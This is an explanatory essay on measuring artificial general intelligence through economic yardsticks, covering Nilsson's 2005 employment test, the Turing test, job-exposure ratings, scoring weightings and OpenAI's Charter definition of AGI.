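# Nilsson's employment test and definitions of AGI by economic impact

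## Work as a yardstick for machine intelligence

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means AI with broad abilities at or above the human level. There is no agreed way of telling when a system has reached it, and some proposals use economic measures. In 2005 the American computer scientist Nils Nilsson suggested an employment test, which measures progress by the fraction of human jobs that machines can acceptably perform. OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, later defined AGI in terms of economically valuable work, and other writers have used profit or economic growth. Work, profit and growth are easier to observe than intelligence, but they also depend on much besides the machine and usually change some time after it has become capable. It is therefore an open question how well they measure what AI systems can do.

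Without an agreed measure, experts disagree about whether AGI has arrived. After OpenAI released its model GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, told reporters it was not unreasonable to feel that "we are now in the AGI era". Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, wrote that AGI had arrived. Toby Walsh, chief scientist of the AI institute at the University of New South Wales, promised to eat his hat if nobody found trivial things that an eight-year-old can do and Astra cannot, according to Information Age's *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree*. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) notes that neither Brockman nor Huang had specified a definition, a test or a threshold of evidence. Earlier in the year, though, Huang had offered as a criterion an AI agent that creates an app worth a billion dollars, even if the app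 is popular only briefly, according to R&D World's *OpenAI says 70% to AGI*. He put the odds of 100,000 such agents building Nvidia at zero.

Much of this disagreement comes from people measuring different things. Musser's *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* separates how general a system is from how good it is. A pocket calculator is superhuman but narrow, while the first large language models (programs that learn to produce text by predicting the next word) were general but barely articulate. Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google cares about generality, so he thinks AGI arrived with those early models. According to il Giornale's *Tutti aspettano l’AGI, ma nessuno sa davvero cos’è*, François Chollet looks for human-like efficiency in learning new things, and Gary Marcus wants human-like reliability. These researchers could agree on all of Astra's test scores and still disagree about whether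 it is AGI.

### The Turing test and its limits

Alan Turing made the oldest attempt to replace arguments about machine intelligence with a measurement in 1950. In his imitation game, an interrogator exchanges text messages with two hidden participants, a woman and a man who pretends to be her. Turing proposed putting a machine in the man's place and seeing whether the interrogator misidentified the participants as often. In most modern versions, the judge has to say which participant is human, and the machine passes if the judge does no better than chance. Popular accounts often add a pass mark based on five minutes of conversation and a 70% figure, but *Who are you?* (2026) points out that those numbers come from a separate prediction Turing made about machines around the year 2000.

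The Turing test measures how hard it is to tell a machine from a person in conversation. Turing's supporters took this as a proxy for much broader ability. The philosopher Daniel Dennett argued that nothing could win the game fairly without being able to perform indefinitely many other intelligent actions. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Artificial Intelligence*, Nilsson's own 1998 textbook defined AI as the field devoted to building something that could pass the test.

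By the 2000s many AI researchers had stopped finding the Turing test useful, mostly for methodological reasons. No program came close to passing, so the test could not distinguish better programs from worse ones, and few people tried to pass it. Blay Whitby had complained in 1996 that it was all or nothing. It did not show what partial success would look like, and a developer whose program failed learned little about what to fix. It also combined many abilities into a single verdict while leaving out others, such as moving about in physical space. Researchers who wanted a better challenge pointed to robot soccer, where teams could compete from the first year with clumsy robots and the organisers made the rules harder as the robots improved. Some also put breadth before excellence, and preferred a program that could write a mediocre report on any subject to one that played brilliant chess.

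The complaint about difficulty no longer holds. Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen found that interrogators judged GPT-4.5, a 2025 OpenAI model, to be human in 73% of games when it was instructed to adopt a persona. *Who are you?* reports that their best set-up for the older GPT-4 reached 49.7%, against 66% for human participants. In *Cultural Competence in Context*, Segersven and Henttonen (2026) expected a newer model to do worse in Finnish, a language with less training data. In 36 games, the judges were right 17 times, wrong 16 times and undecided 3 times. A sample this small could easily miss a modest real ability to spot the machine.

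Segersven and Henttonen found that judges who relied on language, especially on colloquial Finnish as a sign of a human author, did worse than chance. Questions that probed the known weaknesses of language models worked better. The result therefore depends on the judge's skill as well as the machine's, and they conclude that the test shows whether a machine can pass as a credible member of a social group. Passing is a real accomplishment, but it is much less than Dennett hoped for and has not ended the argument about AGI.

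### Why paid work looks attractive

Using work as the measure avoids several of these problems. Work is varied. The US government publishes employment projections for 831 detailed occupations, and few people would call a machine narrow if it could do most of them. Partial success is also easy to interpret, since a machine that can do a tenth of all jobs is ahead of one that can do a twentieth. And because people already pay for the work, someone other than a test designer has decided it is worth doing.

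Using work as the test also changes who judges the machine. On ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of unfamiliar interactive puzzles, Astra scored 62.7% with the standard software set-up of the ARC Prize foundation, which runs the benchmark, and 99.9% with a set-up that preserved OpenAI's reasoning state between requests. OpenAI reported many of the other scores that AGI Society lists. A client who has ordered a set of accounts cares only whether they are right, not which set-up produced them. Clients also bring problems that the developer has never seen. The "Turing-AGI Test" in *how to test for artificial general intelligence* shares this feature because a judge designs an experience for the machine without revealing it in advance. This should measure generality better than a fixed set of questions.

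Performance at work can still be a misleading measure of a machine's intelligence. IEEE Spectrum's *Will We Know Artificial General Intelligence When We See It?* recalls Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to people's nonverbal cues. Similarly, an AI system in an office can seem more capable than it is if a colleague quietly corrects its mistakes, or less capable if nobody gave it access to the right files.

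A deeper objection is that economic value is the wrong thing to measure. Rebecca Johnson, who works on AI evaluation at the University of Sydney, told Information Age that what counts as economically valuable depends on labour markets, regulation and what societies choose to reward, and that an economic definition favours productivity over things like care and ethical judgement. A nursery worker and a parent at home may do much the same work, but only the nursery worker is paid for it. The philosopher Eddy Keming Chen and three co-authors argue in *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?* (Chen, Belkin and colleagues, 2026) that current language models already have general intelligence by the standards people apply to each other. According to a summary of the essay by Erika Johnson of the University of California San Diego, they treat profitability as one possible output of general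 intelligence but not part of its definition.

Both objections are strong against the claim that intelligence *is* the ability to earn money, but weaker if work is treated only as a large and varied sample of things that require intelligence. The sample is skewed because it leaves out unpaid activities, but it is much broader than conversation.

### From capability to economic impact

Several steps separate what a machine can do from its effect on the national accounts. *Capability* is what an AI system can do, whether or not anyone uses it. *Adoption* is how much firms and people use AI for a given kind of work. *Economic impact* is the measurable effect of that use on output, productivity, wages, employment or profit.

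Suppose a developer builds a system that can enter invoices, match payments to bank statements and draw up monthly accounts as well as a trained bookkeeper. The capability now exists, but no economic statistic has changed. Later, a wholesaler with four bookkeepers decides to try the system. The firm has to connect it to its bank and stock records, check the results for a few months and settle who answers for mistakes. Its costs may then fall, but thousands of firms would have to do the same before the effect could show up in national figures.

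Reasoning backward along this chain, from economic output to capability, is much harder. If output statistics stay flat, the system may be unable to keep books, or it may be able to but hardly anyone has bought it. If they rise, something else may be the cause. Economic impact is also a lagging indicator, changing only after capability does.

### Tasks, occupations and the difference between helping and replacing

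The wholesaler bought help with particular tasks. A task is one piece of work, such as matching a payment to an invoice. An occupation is the set of tasks and responsibilities that an employer hires a person to handle. Economists who want to know how much of an occupation AI could do usually start from O*NET, a US government database that describes each occupation by its tasks, its broader work activities and the abilities it requires. They rate each item and add up the ratings.

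The US Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) combined five such ratings in *Artificial Intelligence (AI) exposure categories* (2026), which sorts occupations into four groups from low to very high exposure. Three of the ratings are theoretical, and two of those depend on whether a language model could cut the time for a task by at least half. The remaining two ratings use records of what people do with Anthropic's Claude and Microsoft's Copilot, matched to tasks or work activities. These records do not measure adoption directly, because they do not show whether a person who asked for help with a ledger was a bookkeeper at work.

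BLS says plainly that high exposure does not predict job losses, wages or productivity, or estimate the chance that firms will adopt AI. The theoretical ratings also assume AI capabilities from mid-2023 or earlier, which are dated by the standards of this field.

The categories also do not distinguish between assisting a worker and replacing one, a distinction that is crucial for an employment test. Suppose each of the wholesaler's four bookkeepers works 40 hours a week and spends 30 of them on tasks that the software makes twice as fast. Three quarters of the job counts as exposed under the halving rule, but the software has not taken over any of the tasks. It has freed 15 hours per person, or 60 hours in total, which is one and a half full-time posts. The firm might leave a post empty when someone retires, or it might just as easily keep all four bookkeepers and have them chase late payments,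 which nobody had time for before.

To replace a worker, a machine must cover everything the person was employed to do, either alone or with some reorganizing of the firm. That includes awkward tasks such as calling a supplier about a strange invoice or explaining the books to a tax inspector. A system that can do 90% of the tasks in every occupation might therefore be unable to replace anyone. All five ratings treat an occupation as a collection of independent tasks, as BLS acknowledges, so they cannot show whether one leftover task is enough to keep a person in the job.

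### What the economic statistics measure

Three statistics recur in economic definitions of advanced AI. Gross domestic product (GDP) is the market value of the final goods and services that a country produces in a period. The wage bill is the total that employers pay to workers, in one occupation or in the whole economy. Total factor productivity (TFP) is output per combined unit of labour and capital. Economists estimate its growth by subtraction:

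TFP growth = output growth − α × capital growth − (1 − α) × labour growth

Here α is the share of national income that goes to the owners of capital. If output grows by 3%, capital by 3% and labour by 1%, and α is one third, then TFP grows by about 1.3%. That figure includes all growth in output not explained by labour and capital, whether it comes from better management, better software or measurement error, so a rise in TFP does not by itself indicate that AI is the cause.

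GDP, the wage bill and TFP can respond differently to the same event. Suppose the wholesaler's system improves until one bookkeeper is enough. Three people on $50,000 a year leave, and the firm pays a domestic software company $20,000 a year. Sales stay the same. The wage bill falls by $150,000, the software company's income rises by $20,000 and the wholesaler's profit rises by $130,000. These changes cancel out, so GDP stays the same. TFP rises because the same output now takes less labour. GDP rises once the three former bookkeepers produce something elsewhere, or once the wholesaler uses its savings to expand.

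Even universal adoption might be hard to see in GDP figures. Suppose bookkeepers earn 1% of all wages and wages make up 60% of GDP. If machines took over all bookkeeping at negligible cost, and every bookkeeper found other work at the same pay, output would rise once, by about 0.6%. Spread over ten years, that is 0.06 percentage points of growth a year, less than the routine revisions to GDP figures.

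Jobs can also be weighted by their share of the wage bill. Suppose an economy has ten workers, eight of whom earn $30,000 and two $180,000. A machine that can do the eight lower-paid jobs can do 80% of the jobs but only 40% of the work by market value. Whether it can do "most" work therefore depends on which measure is used.

### The evidence that the definitions need

The definitions apply to different points on the chain from machine capability to economic impact, so they need different evidence. Nilsson's employment test concerns jobs that machines could do, which requires controlled tests of AI on real professional tasks and an argument about what counts as acceptable performance. OpenAI's definition, which refers to most economically valuable work, also had to serve in a commercial contract, so two parties with money at stake had to be able to agree that it had been met. Katja Grace,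 who surveys AI researchers, defines her milestones by machines doing tasks or whole occupations better and more cheaply than people, and her evidence is expert forecasts. Ajeya Cotra, a forecaster, looks for a jump in economic growth, so the relevant evidence is growth theory and economic history. Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft AI, proposed testing whether an AI system can make money, which requires live trials with real customers. Data on AI already in use, from firms' accounts, payroll records and national statistics, are evidence about the last link, between adoption and economic impact.

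## Nilsson's employment test and how it could be scored

Nils Nilsson proposed the employment test in "Human-Level Artificial Intelligence? Be Serious!", an article in *AI Magazine* in 2005. He had worked in AI for most of the field's history, and in *Artificial Intelligence, Employment, and Income* (1984) he had considered whether machines that reason and perceive would put people out of work. Since the mid-1990s he had also been urging AI researchers to put more effort into generally intelligent systems, and not only into specialised tools. The employment test provided a numerical measure of progress toward such systems.

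### The argument and the job list

Nilsson argues that a machine with human-level intelligence should be able to do many of the things that people can do, including jobs. Foresight Institute's *Robo Habilis* quotes the passage in which he proposes measuring progress by "the fraction of these jobs that can be acceptably performed by machines".

This makes the ability to do jobs a necessary condition for human-level AI but not a sufficient one, since machines might do the jobs without human-level intelligence. Nilsson seems to have recognized this. In *The Quest for Artificial Intelligence* (2010), his history of the field, he wrote that human-level AI implies "(at least)" knowing how to build machines that can do what employers now pay people to do.

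Nilsson was vaguer about the pass mark. To pass, programs must be able to do the jobs that humans ordinarily do, which seems to mean all of them. But *Mapping the Landscape of Human-Level Artificial General Intelligence* (Adams, Arel and colleagues, 2012) quotes another passage from Nilsson's article, which refers only to "most of the tasks that humans perform for pay". The difference hardly matters for tracking progress, but anyone announcing that AGI had arrived would need to settle which standard applies.

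Nilsson took 22 example jobs from America's Job Bank, a list of job classifications. He showed students the same sample in *Human-Level Artificial Intelligence & Cognitive Science* (2008), where he put the full list at more than 1,500 jobs. The sample includes financial examiner, computer programmer, paralegal, geographer, maid, dishwasher, roofer's helper and hand packer, and the training required ranges from years to almost none. Nilsson included manual jobs deliberately. He later explained that he had in mind every kind of paid work, from unskilled labour to management.

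Nilsson expected even colleagues aiming for human-level AI to protest that nobody would ever automate all of those jobs. He answered by asking what they thought "human-level" meant, given that humans do all of them. This is a good reply to anyone who accepts the goal, because they must either accept the test or admit that they meant something less than human level.

Pat Hayes and Ken Ford, of the Institute for Human and Machine Cognition in Florida, did not accept Nilsson's goal. By his account, they thought it was in some ways too modest, since programs already beat people at many things. They added that AI need not imitate people any more than aeroplanes imitate birds, and that the world had no shortage of human cognition. Nilsson answered that employers would always be tempted by machines that cost less than people, and that scientists would keep modelling the brain to understand it. His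 answer convincingly explains why the research will continue, but it does not show that human jobs are the right measure of intelligence, which was one of the points Hayes and Ford doubted.

### Whether machines could do a job, not whether they do it

Later in the article, Nilsson qualified the test, writing that it could set aside whether jobs had actually been automated and consider instead whether "we have the capability to automate them". Luke Muehlhauser, who then ran the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), notes this qualification in a footnote to MIRI's *What is AGI?* (2013). Katja Grace's surveys later made the same distinction with the phrase "feasibility, not adoption".

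The qualification means that the employment test measures capability rather than economic impact, despite its name. *Measuring the Occupational Impact of AI* lists factors other than capability that affect whether machines replace people on a large scale, including the relative cost of labour, how firms organise work and how demand responds. These factors affect payroll data but have nothing to do with how intelligent a machine is, so a scorer cannot use payroll data to determine the result.

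Part of Nilsson's reason was that many of today's jobs will probably disappear, as buggy-whip making did. Autor (2015) reports in *Why Are There Still So Many Jobs?* that farming's share of the US workforce fell from 41% in 1900 to 2% in 2000, and he attributes most of the fall to technology, including automated machinery.

Disappearing jobs are poor evidence of what machines can do, though. The buggy whip trade ended because people bought cars, not because a machine could make whips as well as a craftsman. A tractor cannot do a farmhand's job, but one driver with a tractor can do the work of many farmhands. Scoring the test by counting lost farm jobs would credit twentieth-century farm machinery with up to 39 percentage points of progress toward human-level intelligence.

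The typist is a more recent case. Ernest Davis, a computer scientist at New York University, discusses it in *Using human skills taxonomies and tests as measures of artificial intelligence*, a chapter for the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries. He points out that word processors largely displaced typists without being able to feed paper or change a ribbon. They also could not give a frank opinion of a letter, as a typist could. The job disappeared because managers began typing for themselves. A strict scorer in 1995 would therefore have had to record "typist" as a job that machines could not fully do, even though hardly anyone still had it.

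### One educable system or many narrow programs

In the passage that Adams and colleagues quote, Nilsson argued for trying to pass the test by building general-purpose, "educable" systems that could learn any of the thousands of jobs people do, rather than a special-purpose system for each job. Such a system would start with a limited set of built-in abilities, including the ability to improve by learning.

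Nilsson's reasons are clearest in a challenge he set in 1996 and repeats in his history. He asked for a robot that could run errands in an ordinary office building and stay at work for a year without going back to the factory for reprogramming. He did not think its builders could foresee everything people in the building would ask for, so the robot would have to learn some tasks on the spot. The same problem is much worse across 1,500 occupations whose duties keep changing. When he proposed general-purpose robots in the 1970s and 1980s, sponsors were not always persuaded and sometimes asked what exactly the robot was going to do.

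The employment test as he worded it does not enforce this preference. It counts the jobs that *machines*, in the plural, can do, so 1,500 programs that each do one job score as well as a single program that has learned all 1,500. Adams and colleagues call this the "big switch statement" problem, after a programming construct that checks which case applies and runs the matching code. A developer could put a switch in front of a large collection of narrow programs and present the result as one system. Muehlhauser describes a similar "Kludge AI", which is superhuman at a few tasks, terrible at most, and not necessarily able to apply what it learns in one area to another.

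AI researchers have been wrong before about which achievements require general intelligence. In 1958 Allen Newell and his co-authors wrote that a successful chess machine would seem to have reached the core of human intellect. Machines later beat the best players without being able to do much else. Muehlhauser admits that in the 1960s he might have taken a self-driving car as a sign of AGI. Google built one partly by mapping almost every road in great detail beforehand, which is not how people learn to drive.

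Adams and colleagues allow that human intelligence may be something like a big switch. They also point out that if many of the tasks involve learning, the programs behind the switch would have to be capable learners. Nilsson raised the same question in the 2008 lecture, asking his students whether some combination of skills such as game playing, speech recognition and expert judgement would add up to human-level AI, and he left it open.

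The objection seems strongest when the score is low, because a developer can find shortcuts for one job or for ten. Finding a separate shortcut for each of 1,500 jobs, with all their odd duties, and revising them as the work changes would take so much effort that a general learner would probably be easier to build. A score of 95% would therefore be good evidence of generality, though a score of 5% would be weak evidence.

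A stricter version of the test could enforce Nilsson's preference directly. The same system would have to do every job, the examiners would draw the jobs at random after the developers had finished, and the system would get only the training an employer gives a new recruit. Adams and colleagues set a similar condition as their first requirement for an AGI architecture, which is that new tasks must not require anyone to reprogram the system.

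### The AGI roadmap and the vocational exams

The roadmap came out of a workshop at the University of Tennessee in October 2009. Its participants thought human intelligence was too varied for a comprehensive, fine-grained measure of AGI to be practical, so Adams and colleagues adopted Nilsson's goal as a pragmatic one they could agree on. They drew a map with two axes taken from developmental psychology. One follows Jean Piaget's stages of a child's individual development, and the other follows Lev Vygotsky's ideas about how children learn through other people and their culture. The map's milestones include preschool, school, reading and learning unfamiliar video games. Its far corner is labeled "Human-Level AGI (Nilsson)".

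The employment test needed milestones like these because machines in 2009 could do many tasks but very few whole jobs. Its score might have stayed near zero for years while research advanced. Critics had made the same complaint about the Turing test.

Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak had doubted that a robot would ever walk into an unfamiliar house and make a cup of coffee. The roadmap's version of this task is a milestone that covers a small part of a real job. The robot knocks on a stranger's door, explains itself, finds the kitchen, makes coffee the way the householder likes it and serves it in another room. It may ask questions, but nobody may physically help it. Adams and colleagues call this a special case of the employment test, and Foresight Institute notes that the job of maid and housekeeping cleaner on Nilsson's list already includes it.

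The roadmap also uses a fraction, but of abilities instead of jobs. It lists 14 areas of competence, such as perception, memory, planning and social interaction. A system that did well on tests covering a quarter of them, in several settings, could claim interesting progress. Half would be very substantial progress, and at 90% the system would be almost there. Adams and colleagues describe this as a qualitative guide, not a rigorous percentage.

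To make the test easier to administer, Muehlhauser suggested drawing up a fixed list of economically important jobs, writing a vocational exam for each and measuring how well machines do on the exams. For a truck driver, the exam could be the written and driving tests for a US commercial licence. He thought the employment test was probably harder than the Turing test, the coffee test or a test in which a robot earns a university degree. He leaned toward the employment test as his working definition of AGI, though he expected to replace it within 20 years.

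Others have reduced the number of jobs. The roboticist Rodney Brooks chose two working roles to make the idea of AGI concrete, and conceded that others would have done just as well. The 2022 version of Wikipedia's *Artificial general intelligence* described Nilsson's test as a machine doing *an* economically important job at least as well as a human, which is a far weaker condition than Nilsson's. An electronic calculator might meet it, because "computer" was once the job title of a person who did calculations.

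### A worked score

To produce a score, someone has to make a list of jobs, decide for each one whether machines can do it acceptably and decide how much each job counts:

score = Σ wᵢaᵢ / Σ wᵢ

Here aᵢ is 1 if machines can acceptably do job *i* and 0 if they cannot, and wᵢ is the weight of that job. Nilsson's "fraction of these jobs" most naturally means that every job title has the same weight. The weight could also be the number of workers in the job, or their total pay.

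Take a small town with four occupations from Nilsson's list, with invented numbers and salaries. Machines can do the first two.

| Occupation | Workers | Pay per worker | Wage bill | Can machines do it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Financial examiner | 10 | $150,000 | $1.5 million | Yes |
| Paralegal | 20 | $60,000 | $1.2 million | Yes |
| Security guard | 30 | $40,000 | $1.2 million | No |
| Dishwasher | 40 | $30,000 | $1.2 million | No |

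Machines can do the jobs under two of the four titles, so they score 50% by title. Those jobs employ 30 of the 100 workers, so the same machines score 30% by number of workers. The jobs also account for $2.7 million of the $5.1 million wage bill, so the score by wages is about 53%.

Each weighting has a weakness. Counting titles is closest to the idea of breadth, because additional workers in the same job need no new abilities. But it depends on how statisticians divide up the work. If they split dishwashers into three titles by type of kitchen, the score falls from 50% to 33%. This is a practical problem, since America's Job Bank had nearly twice as many titles as the US government's employment projections. Counting workers avoids this problem but gives a lot of weight to common jobs. Counting wages makes the score depend on everything that affects pay, including bargaining power and licensing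 rules. If the financial examiners' salaries doubled, the wage-bill score would rise from 53% to about 64% without any improvement in the machines. All three weightings ignore unpaid work.

Suppose employers in the town then replace the examiners and paralegals with machines. A year later, someone redraws the list from the jobs that people still do. The new list has two job titles, 70 workers and a wage bill of $2.4 million, and machines can do neither job. The score is now 0% under every weighting, down from as much as 53%, because the jobs that machines took over are no longer on the list.

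The distortion remains if the machines also learn to do the security guard's job. The original list then gives 75% by titles, 60% by workers and about 76% by wages, while the redrawn list gives 50%, 43% and 50%. If jobs are dropped from the list as firms automate them, the list is gradually reduced to jobs that machines cannot do.

Nilsson's qualification solves only half of this problem. A job counts as soon as machines could do it, so slow adoption doesn't lower the score. But whoever scores the test still has to keep vanished jobs on the list, which means fixing the list at a particular date. His remark about "today's jobs" suggests that he had something like this in mind.

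A fixed list of jobs goes out of date. The MIT Work of the Future Task Force (2020) estimated that more than 60% of the jobs done in 2018 had not yet been "invented" in 1940. A machine could do every job on a 1940 list and still be unable to do most of the jobs people had in 2018.

The work done under a job title also changes over time. Scholl and Hanson (2019), in *Testing The Automation Revolution Hypothesis*, studied 1,505 expert reports on how automated 832 types of US job were between 1999 and 2019. The features that best predicted automation stayed the same over those 20 years, but the jobs became better suited to automation. A machine may therefore deserve credit for doing the 2019 version of a job even if it could not have done the 1999 version.

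The best solution is probably to publish two scores. One would use a dated list of jobs, with a description of the work and weights fixed at that date, and would show whether machines have improved. The other would use current jobs and show how much of the work people do now machines still cannot do.

### What a human could score

No single person could pass the employment test, because nobody is a competent geographer, roofer's helper, marriage counsellor and engine assembler, let alone competent in 1,500 occupations. The test compares a machine with the whole workforce, which is an odd reading of "human-level".

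Muehlhauser raises this objection to his own vocational exams, calling them a bit "unfair". He replies that many unusually skilled people could pass nearly all the exams given a whole lifetime to train for each. An AGI with near-perfect memory, faster thinking and no need for sleep could presumably learn the skills much sooner. The claim about people is impossible to check, and it applies only to the unusually skilled. But it does point to the ability to learn whichever job one ends up with, which a person has and a narrow program lacks.

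The objection also affects how to read a partial score. Suppose a typical adult, with ordinary training for each job, could do 20% of the titles acceptably. This figure is a guess worth measuring. A single system that scored 30% would then be more versatile than most people, yet its score would put it less than a third of the way to human level. This comparison would not hold if the 30% came from several hundred separate programs, so the scorer needs to say how many systems contributed.

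### Jobs that call for a human or a body

Some jobs are closed to machines for reasons other than ability. The law may require a licensed person to sign a document, or customers may want to deal with a human. Nilsson's qualification fully resolves the problem of legal barriers. If a machine can do everything a financial examiner does except hold the licence, it has the capability and the scorer should count the job.

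Preference is more difficult, because the human may be part of what the customer is buying. Marriage and family counsellor is on Nilsson's list, and a machine might give advice as good as a human counsellor's but still fail to help a couple who feel that nobody is really listening to them. A scorer could hide from clients whether their counsellor was a machine, but that would turn the employment test back into a Turing test, at least for this job. It would be simpler to exclude the few jobs in which being human is most of the service and publish a list of them.

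Manual jobs affect the score much more. By a rough count, eight of Nilsson's 22 jobs are mainly manual, and perhaps six more, such as security guard, tour guide and receptionist, need somebody on the premises. That leaves eight that a system without a body could plausibly do in full, so its score by titles could not go much above 36%, however clever it was.

Critics can fairly say that the employment test measures robot hardware as well as intelligence. A paralysed person may be brilliant but unable to wash a dish. But manual work also takes a good deal of intelligence. The coffee-making robot has to recognise unfamiliar objects, follow gestures, plan and recover from mistakes, and Adams and colleagues thought the task demanding enough to serve as a Turing test for robots. Nilsson's office challenge contains a sensible compromise, since the robot had to do only what a person could reasonably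 expect given its sensors and arms. The employment test has no such allowance, but a scorer could add one by reporting desk jobs separately, as long as nobody presented that figure as the share of all human work.

### Human exams and machine competence

Muehlhauser's exams would make the test easy to run, but they would work only if passing an exam meant the same thing for a machine as for a person. Davis argues that it does not, because people design exams to distinguish between human candidates and so leave out what every candidate can be expected to know or do.

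Davis gives four reasons for caution. Tasks that are easy for people can be hard for machines, so a program might explain what happens to the particles in a block of iron when it melts but be unable to say whether a person can fold a watermelon. Machines may also make mistakes because of changes that no person would notice, such as a stray space at the end of a line. Exams rarely test common sense or reward a candidate for saying "I don't know", although both matter at work. Finally, machines make rare but grotesque errors, as when a self-driving car mistook a truck for a billboard and crashed, killing someone. Davis was writing when GPT-3, a language model from 2020, was still new, so his examples are a poor guide to what current systems get wrong, but his reasoning about exams does not depend on them.

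He also describes how a program can do well on a test without having the skill it is supposed to measure. Researchers had collected pairs of English sentences and trained programs to determine whether the second followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. The programs did fairly well, and people took this as progress toward understanding. Researchers later found that a program could often get the answer from the second sentence alone, because the crowd workers who wrote the sentences had fallen into habits, such as adding a "not" to create a contradiction.

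Rare errors are the most serious problem for an exam meant to stand in for a job. Suppose a machine bookkeeper makes a ruinous mistake, at random, in one of every 1,000 entries on average. In an exam with 100 entries, there is about a 90% chance that no such mistake will appear, since 0.999¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.90. Examiners would need about 3,000 entries to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one. Human candidates can make rare blunders too, but examiners know from long experience what kinds of mistakes people make and how colleagues catch them.

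Davis recommends testing a system on a well-defined task in a particular workplace, with flawed data and unusual cases included. He prefers a description of the system's strengths and weaknesses to a score between 0 and 100. His criticism applies strongly to the vocational exams but less to Nilsson's wording, which requires that machines do the job acceptably and does not mention exams. A long trial at real work, like the year that Nilsson wanted his office robot to last, would expose many of the faults that worry Davis. It would also cost far more than an exam, and a full score would require a trial for every job on the list.

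## OpenAI's definition and the attempt to use it in a contract

In its Charter, published in April 2018, OpenAI says its mission is to ensure that AGI benefits all of humanity, and defines AGI in passing as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Like Nilsson, OpenAI compared machines with people at work. But Nilsson proposed a scale on which machines could score 5% or 50%, while the Charter sets a threshold that a system either meets or doesn't.

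OpenAI attached consequences to the AGI threshold in its Charter. It promised that if a safety-conscious project came close to building AGI first, it would stop competing with that project and start helping it. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance of success within two years, so OpenAI would have to apply its definition to another project's unfinished system. From 2019 the term AGI also mattered in OpenAI's dealings with Microsoft, and the two companies had opposite interests in how it was interpreted.

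### What the Charter's words leave open

"Highly autonomous" could refer to how well a system works without supervision or to how much people let it do alone. According to *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's September 2026 launch post for the model, Astra makes sensible assumptions when a user doesn't answer its questions, but waits for input on consequential decisions. Some readers would see the waiting as a lack of autonomy, but others would answer that a junior accountant who asks before wiring a million dollars is no less able to do the job.

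In Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, Brockman said that people must keep oversight and control of AI forever. If autonomy means permission to act alone, OpenAI could build extraordinarily capable systems and, by its own policy, never have AGI. Defining autonomy as the ability to act alone avoids this odd result, but testers would then have to withdraw supervision to see what the system does.

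*The OpenAI Mission*, which Brockman wrote in 2019 with Ilya Sutskever, another of OpenAI's founders, uses the weaker phrase "automated systems" where the Charter has "highly autonomous systems". A payroll program is automated, but few people would call it highly autonomous. The post also describes a computer system that works with "minimal human input", so Brockman and Sutskever probably meant the same thing as the Charter, but a lawyer could argue that the two phrases set different standards.

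"Outperform humans" is a higher standard than Nilsson's, since he asked only for acceptable work. How high depends on which humans are meant, because outperforming the median bookkeeper is easier than outperforming the best bookkeeper in the country or a firm of forty bookkeepers. Brockman and Sutskever pointed out that companies already surpass individual human abilities and compared AGI to a "hyper-effective company", which suggests a demanding comparison. People also use AI at work now, and if the bookkeeper in the comparison may use last year's model, the standard rises with every release.

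The Charter does not mention cost either. A system that prepares a better tax return for $5,000 outperforms an accountant who charges $300, but few clients would hire it. One reader would count the system because the definition is about ability, while another would object that work has no economic value at a price nobody will pay.

To apply the word "most" in the Charter's definition, a reader has to choose a unit. Nilsson's test raised the question of how to weight jobs, but the Charter refers to work, so a reader could also count tasks or hours. Suppose an accounts office handles 100 tasks a month. Ninety of them take ten minutes each, and the other ten take 13.5 hours each. A system that can do only the short tasks covers 90% of the tasks but 10% of the hours.

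Counting by market value causes a different problem, because prices change once machines do the work. Suppose machines learn to do work that accounts for $60 of every $100 an economy spends on labour, which is "most" of it. Competition then cuts the price of that work by 90%, to $6, and customers go on buying the same amount. The machines now do $6 worth of work out of $46, or 13%, although they are as capable as before. To avoid this, the scorer would have to use prices from before machines did the work.

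"Economically valuable work" includes physical work, so one reader can fairly insist that the definition requires robots that cook, clean and lay bricks. Another can answer that a system could do "most" of the work without a body if desk work makes up more than half of the total. Whether it does depends on the country and the unit used to measure work. Judging by job titles, a system without a body could plausibly do only about eight of the 22 jobs in Nilsson's sample. The Charter also refers to "systems", in the plural, so it is as unclear as Nilsson's wording about whether a large collection of narrow programs would count.

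These disputes matter little in a mission statement, where the phrase conveys a rough idea of what OpenAI is trying to build. Journalists often change its wording without anyone noticing. For example, Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra, its most powerful model yet*, gives OpenAI's definition as a system that can do *all* economically valuable work as well as or better than humans. Her version requires the system to do more of this work than the Charter does, but allows it to match humans rather than outperform them.

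### "Generally smarter than humans"

OpenAI has also defined AGI as AI systems that are generally smarter than humans. *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived* (Constantin, 2026) gives only this definition, not the Charter's. Rebecca Johnson, an AI evaluation researcher, objects to the Charter's emphasis on economic value and sees a different fault in this definition. In comments to Information Age, she asked which humans OpenAI meant, what the systems had to be smarter at, and what tools or memory they could use.

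The two definitions can give different results. A system that could answer any scientific question brilliantly but could not carry out a week's work would be smarter than people but not highly autonomous. A less clever system might outperform people at most paid work because it was fast, careful and able to work without rest.

In November 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told an energy conference in Abu Dhabi that AI was now "mostly smarter" than the smartest scientists, according to Daily Sabah's *AI models smarter than brightest scientists*. He claimed less about white-collar jobs, saying that AI "mostly can do a lot of parts of that". If Altman is right, AI has come close to meeting the definition based on being smarter, but it is much less clear that it has met the Charter's, since a system can do many parts of a job and still be unable to do the whole job.

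### Microsoft's licence and the profit threshold

On 22 July 2019 OpenAI announced an investment from Microsoft. OpenAI needed a lot of money for computing power but did not want to change its focus by building a product, so it said it would license some of its "pre-AGI technologies", with Microsoft as its preferred partner. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) collected this announcement and later statements from OpenAI's website in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*.

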